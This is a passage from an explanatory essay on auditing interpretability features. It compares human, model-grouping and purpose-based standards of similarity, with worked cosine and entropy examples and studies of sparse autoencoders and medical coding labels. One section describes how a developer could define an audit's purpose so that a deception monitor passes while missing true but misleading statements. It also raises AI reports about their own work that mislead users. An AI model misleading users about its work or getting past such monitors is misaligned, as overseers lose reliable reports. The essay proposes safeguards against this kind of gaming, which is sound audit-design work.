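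Tidy-looking neurons are not much better evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns in the top examples of random directions about as often as in those of trained neurons. Neurons aren't entirely arbitrary, however, because the nonlinear functions that networks apply to each neuron separately concentrate meaning in single neurons to some extent.

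Stretching the activations causes more trouble than rotating them, because it can change which inputs are closest. For example, if three inputs have activations a = (1, 1), b = (3, 1) and c = (1, 2), then a is closer to c than to b by cosine similarity, but tripling the first number in each makes a closer to b.

| | a and b | a and c | Closer to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| original activations | 0.89 | 0.95 | c |
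| first number tripled | 0.98 | 0.96 | b |

The next layer can undo the tripling by dividing by three, so both versions of the network give the same output for every input. Cosine similarity therefore depends on how each direction is scaled (mathematically, on the choice of inner product), and the network's behaviour doesn't determine that scaling.

SAEs have the same problem. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, list the instability of learned latents among the reasons to doubt that SAEs are reliable. In the first-letter study, changing how many latents an SAE could use at once changed which words a latent covered, even though the model stayed the same.

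These results show that a model's notion of similarity can't be equated with cosine similarity or with whatever one SAE finds, but the model could still have groupings. An auditor could count two inputs as alike if swapping their activations leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This definition gives the same answer for the stretched network and the original, because the later layers compensate for the stretching.

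The model standard requires the auditor to specify which behaviour matters. Swapping the activations of a French request for poison and an English one might change the language of the reply but leave the refusal in place. The two requests would then count as similar when predicting refusal but not when predicting the reply's language. The model standard is therefore most defensible when the auditor has already decided what to predict.

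### Letting the purpose decide

On the third view, an auditor starts with a question, which determines the respects in which things count as similar. This view relies on the point from *Respects for Similarity* that things can be judged similar only in some respect. People and models group things in too many ways to supply a single set of respects, but a question such as "Can users rely on the assistant's reports about its own work?" narrows the choice considerably. For that question, a misleading truth is similar to a lie, because both leave the user with a false belief about the work. The auditor then reports the human category that suits the question, the model's grouping, and how the two differ.

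Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, developed a similar method, although it uses a model's outputs instead of its internal features. They begin with a graph of human concepts that links specific concepts to general ones, such as oak to tree. They place the model's probability for each answer on the graph and add up the probabilities at each level. If the model's uncertainty mostly disappears one level up, its confusions fit the human grouping.

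They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ v log₂ v, where the v's are the probabilities at one level. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph 60% for shark, 20% for whale and 20% for dolphin, which has an entropy of 1.37 bits. The result one level up depends on the graph:

| Grouping | Probabilities one level up | Entropy | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| biological | fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 0.97 | 29% |
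| visual | large ocean animals 100% | 0 | 100% |

The model's answer is the same in both rows. Boggust and colleagues found a similar case in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide with a built-in hierarchy that groups sharks with fish. They say the right response depends on the use. Someone who needs biological distinctions should consider training on different data, since gills and blowholes are hardly visible at that size. Someone who cares only about appearance could redraw the graph.

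An auditor with enough freedom to redraw the graph could find one that excuses almost any error. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the model may have confused elephants with mushrooms because both are grey, and a graph arranged by colour would make that mistake look reasonable. The auditor therefore has to settle the purpose before seeing the results. In the original hierarchy, half of the model's mistakes involved at least four separate high-level concepts, and moving sharks next to whales would excuse few of those.

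Boggust and colleagues' study of medical records shows how purpose influences real experts' judgments. MIMIC-III is a collection of hospital notes labelled with codes from ICD-9, a classification of diseases and procedures. The researchers showed four coding experts how the labels in 3,372 notes were spread over the classification. Heart disease and diabetes were common, and codes for pregnancy and childbirth were rare. A professional coder thought this made sense for a large hospital. Two experts who oversee coding nationally saw the same data but wanted the labels to work in other settings, and they worried that a model trained on these notes would do badly in specialist clinics.

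The experts also objected to how often the notes used codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, which can delay insurance payments. The World Health Organization had addressed this by making the codes more specific in the next edition, ICD-10. A gap between a human classification and its use in practice can therefore be a reason to change the classification.

This is modest support for the purpose standard. Only seven experts took part in the two interview studies, and the researchers didn't compare their method with any other. The medical study examined labels in a dataset, not a model. To use the approach on internal features, an auditor would have to replace the output probabilities with something like the activity of latents, and would then face all the same doubts about which latents to trust.

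### Who sets the purpose

If an audit's purpose determines what counts as deception, whoever sets the purpose controls the concept. A developer whose monitor catches most lies but few true, misleading statements could say the audit is meant to detect false statements. The monitor would then pass, and missing a true statement that misled a user would not count as a failure.

Boggust and colleagues see a similar risk in their own method, because a graph of concepts captures knowledge that is easy to formalise, and this may favour groups that already dominate a field. They add that doctors with different training organise diseases differently, so a model can match a governing body's standard without matching a hospital's or an individual clinician's.

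To guard against a self-serving purpose, the auditor can write down the question and the membership rule before looking at the feature, and someone other than the developer can choose them. The auditor can also score the feature under at least one rival definition. For example, a report that gave separate figures for lies and misleading truths would let readers object to the developer's definition. These steps expose a self-serving purpose but can't prove that any purpose is the right one. That judgement has to come from outside the audit, from a law, a contract or an argument about what users are owed.

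The objection also applies to the other two standards, though less visibly. Someone has to choose whose category counts and which behaviour defines the model's groupings, and a developer could bias either choice.

Labels also outlast the purposes they were created for. A team might validate a "dangerous request" feature for flagging conversations that staff will read, where false alarms do little harm. A year later, another team might find the label and use the feature to block requests automatically. The feature would block 100 harmless requests in every 1,000. Under the purpose standard, the label should include its purpose, for example "dangerous request, for human review".

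### What each standard requires of an audit report

The three standards ask for different evidence, and would produce different reports about the chatbot.

| Standard | What the auditor has to supply | Main finding about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| human category | who labelled the cases, by what rule and with how much disagreement; precision and recall | The feature covers half of the dangerous requests, and half of the requests it covers are harmless. |
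| model grouping | a neutral name; evidence that the grouping appears with other methods and settings; its effect on a stated behaviour | The chatbot refuses 87.5% of requests that name a drug and 1.5% of the rest. |
| purpose | the question, who chose it and the respects it makes relevant; both groupings and the gap | For preventing dangerous answers, the gap is the 100 dangerous requests that name no drug. The chatbot answered 95 of them. |

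The refusal rates alone don't show that the feature causes the refusals, so the auditor would also need a steering test.

The purpose report takes the most work because it needs most of what goes into the other two. It is also the only one that shows the developer where to look. From the human-category report alone, a developer would learn that the label was wrong but not which dangerous requests get through. A developer with only the model-grouping report could predict most refusals without learning that any of the requests were dangerous.
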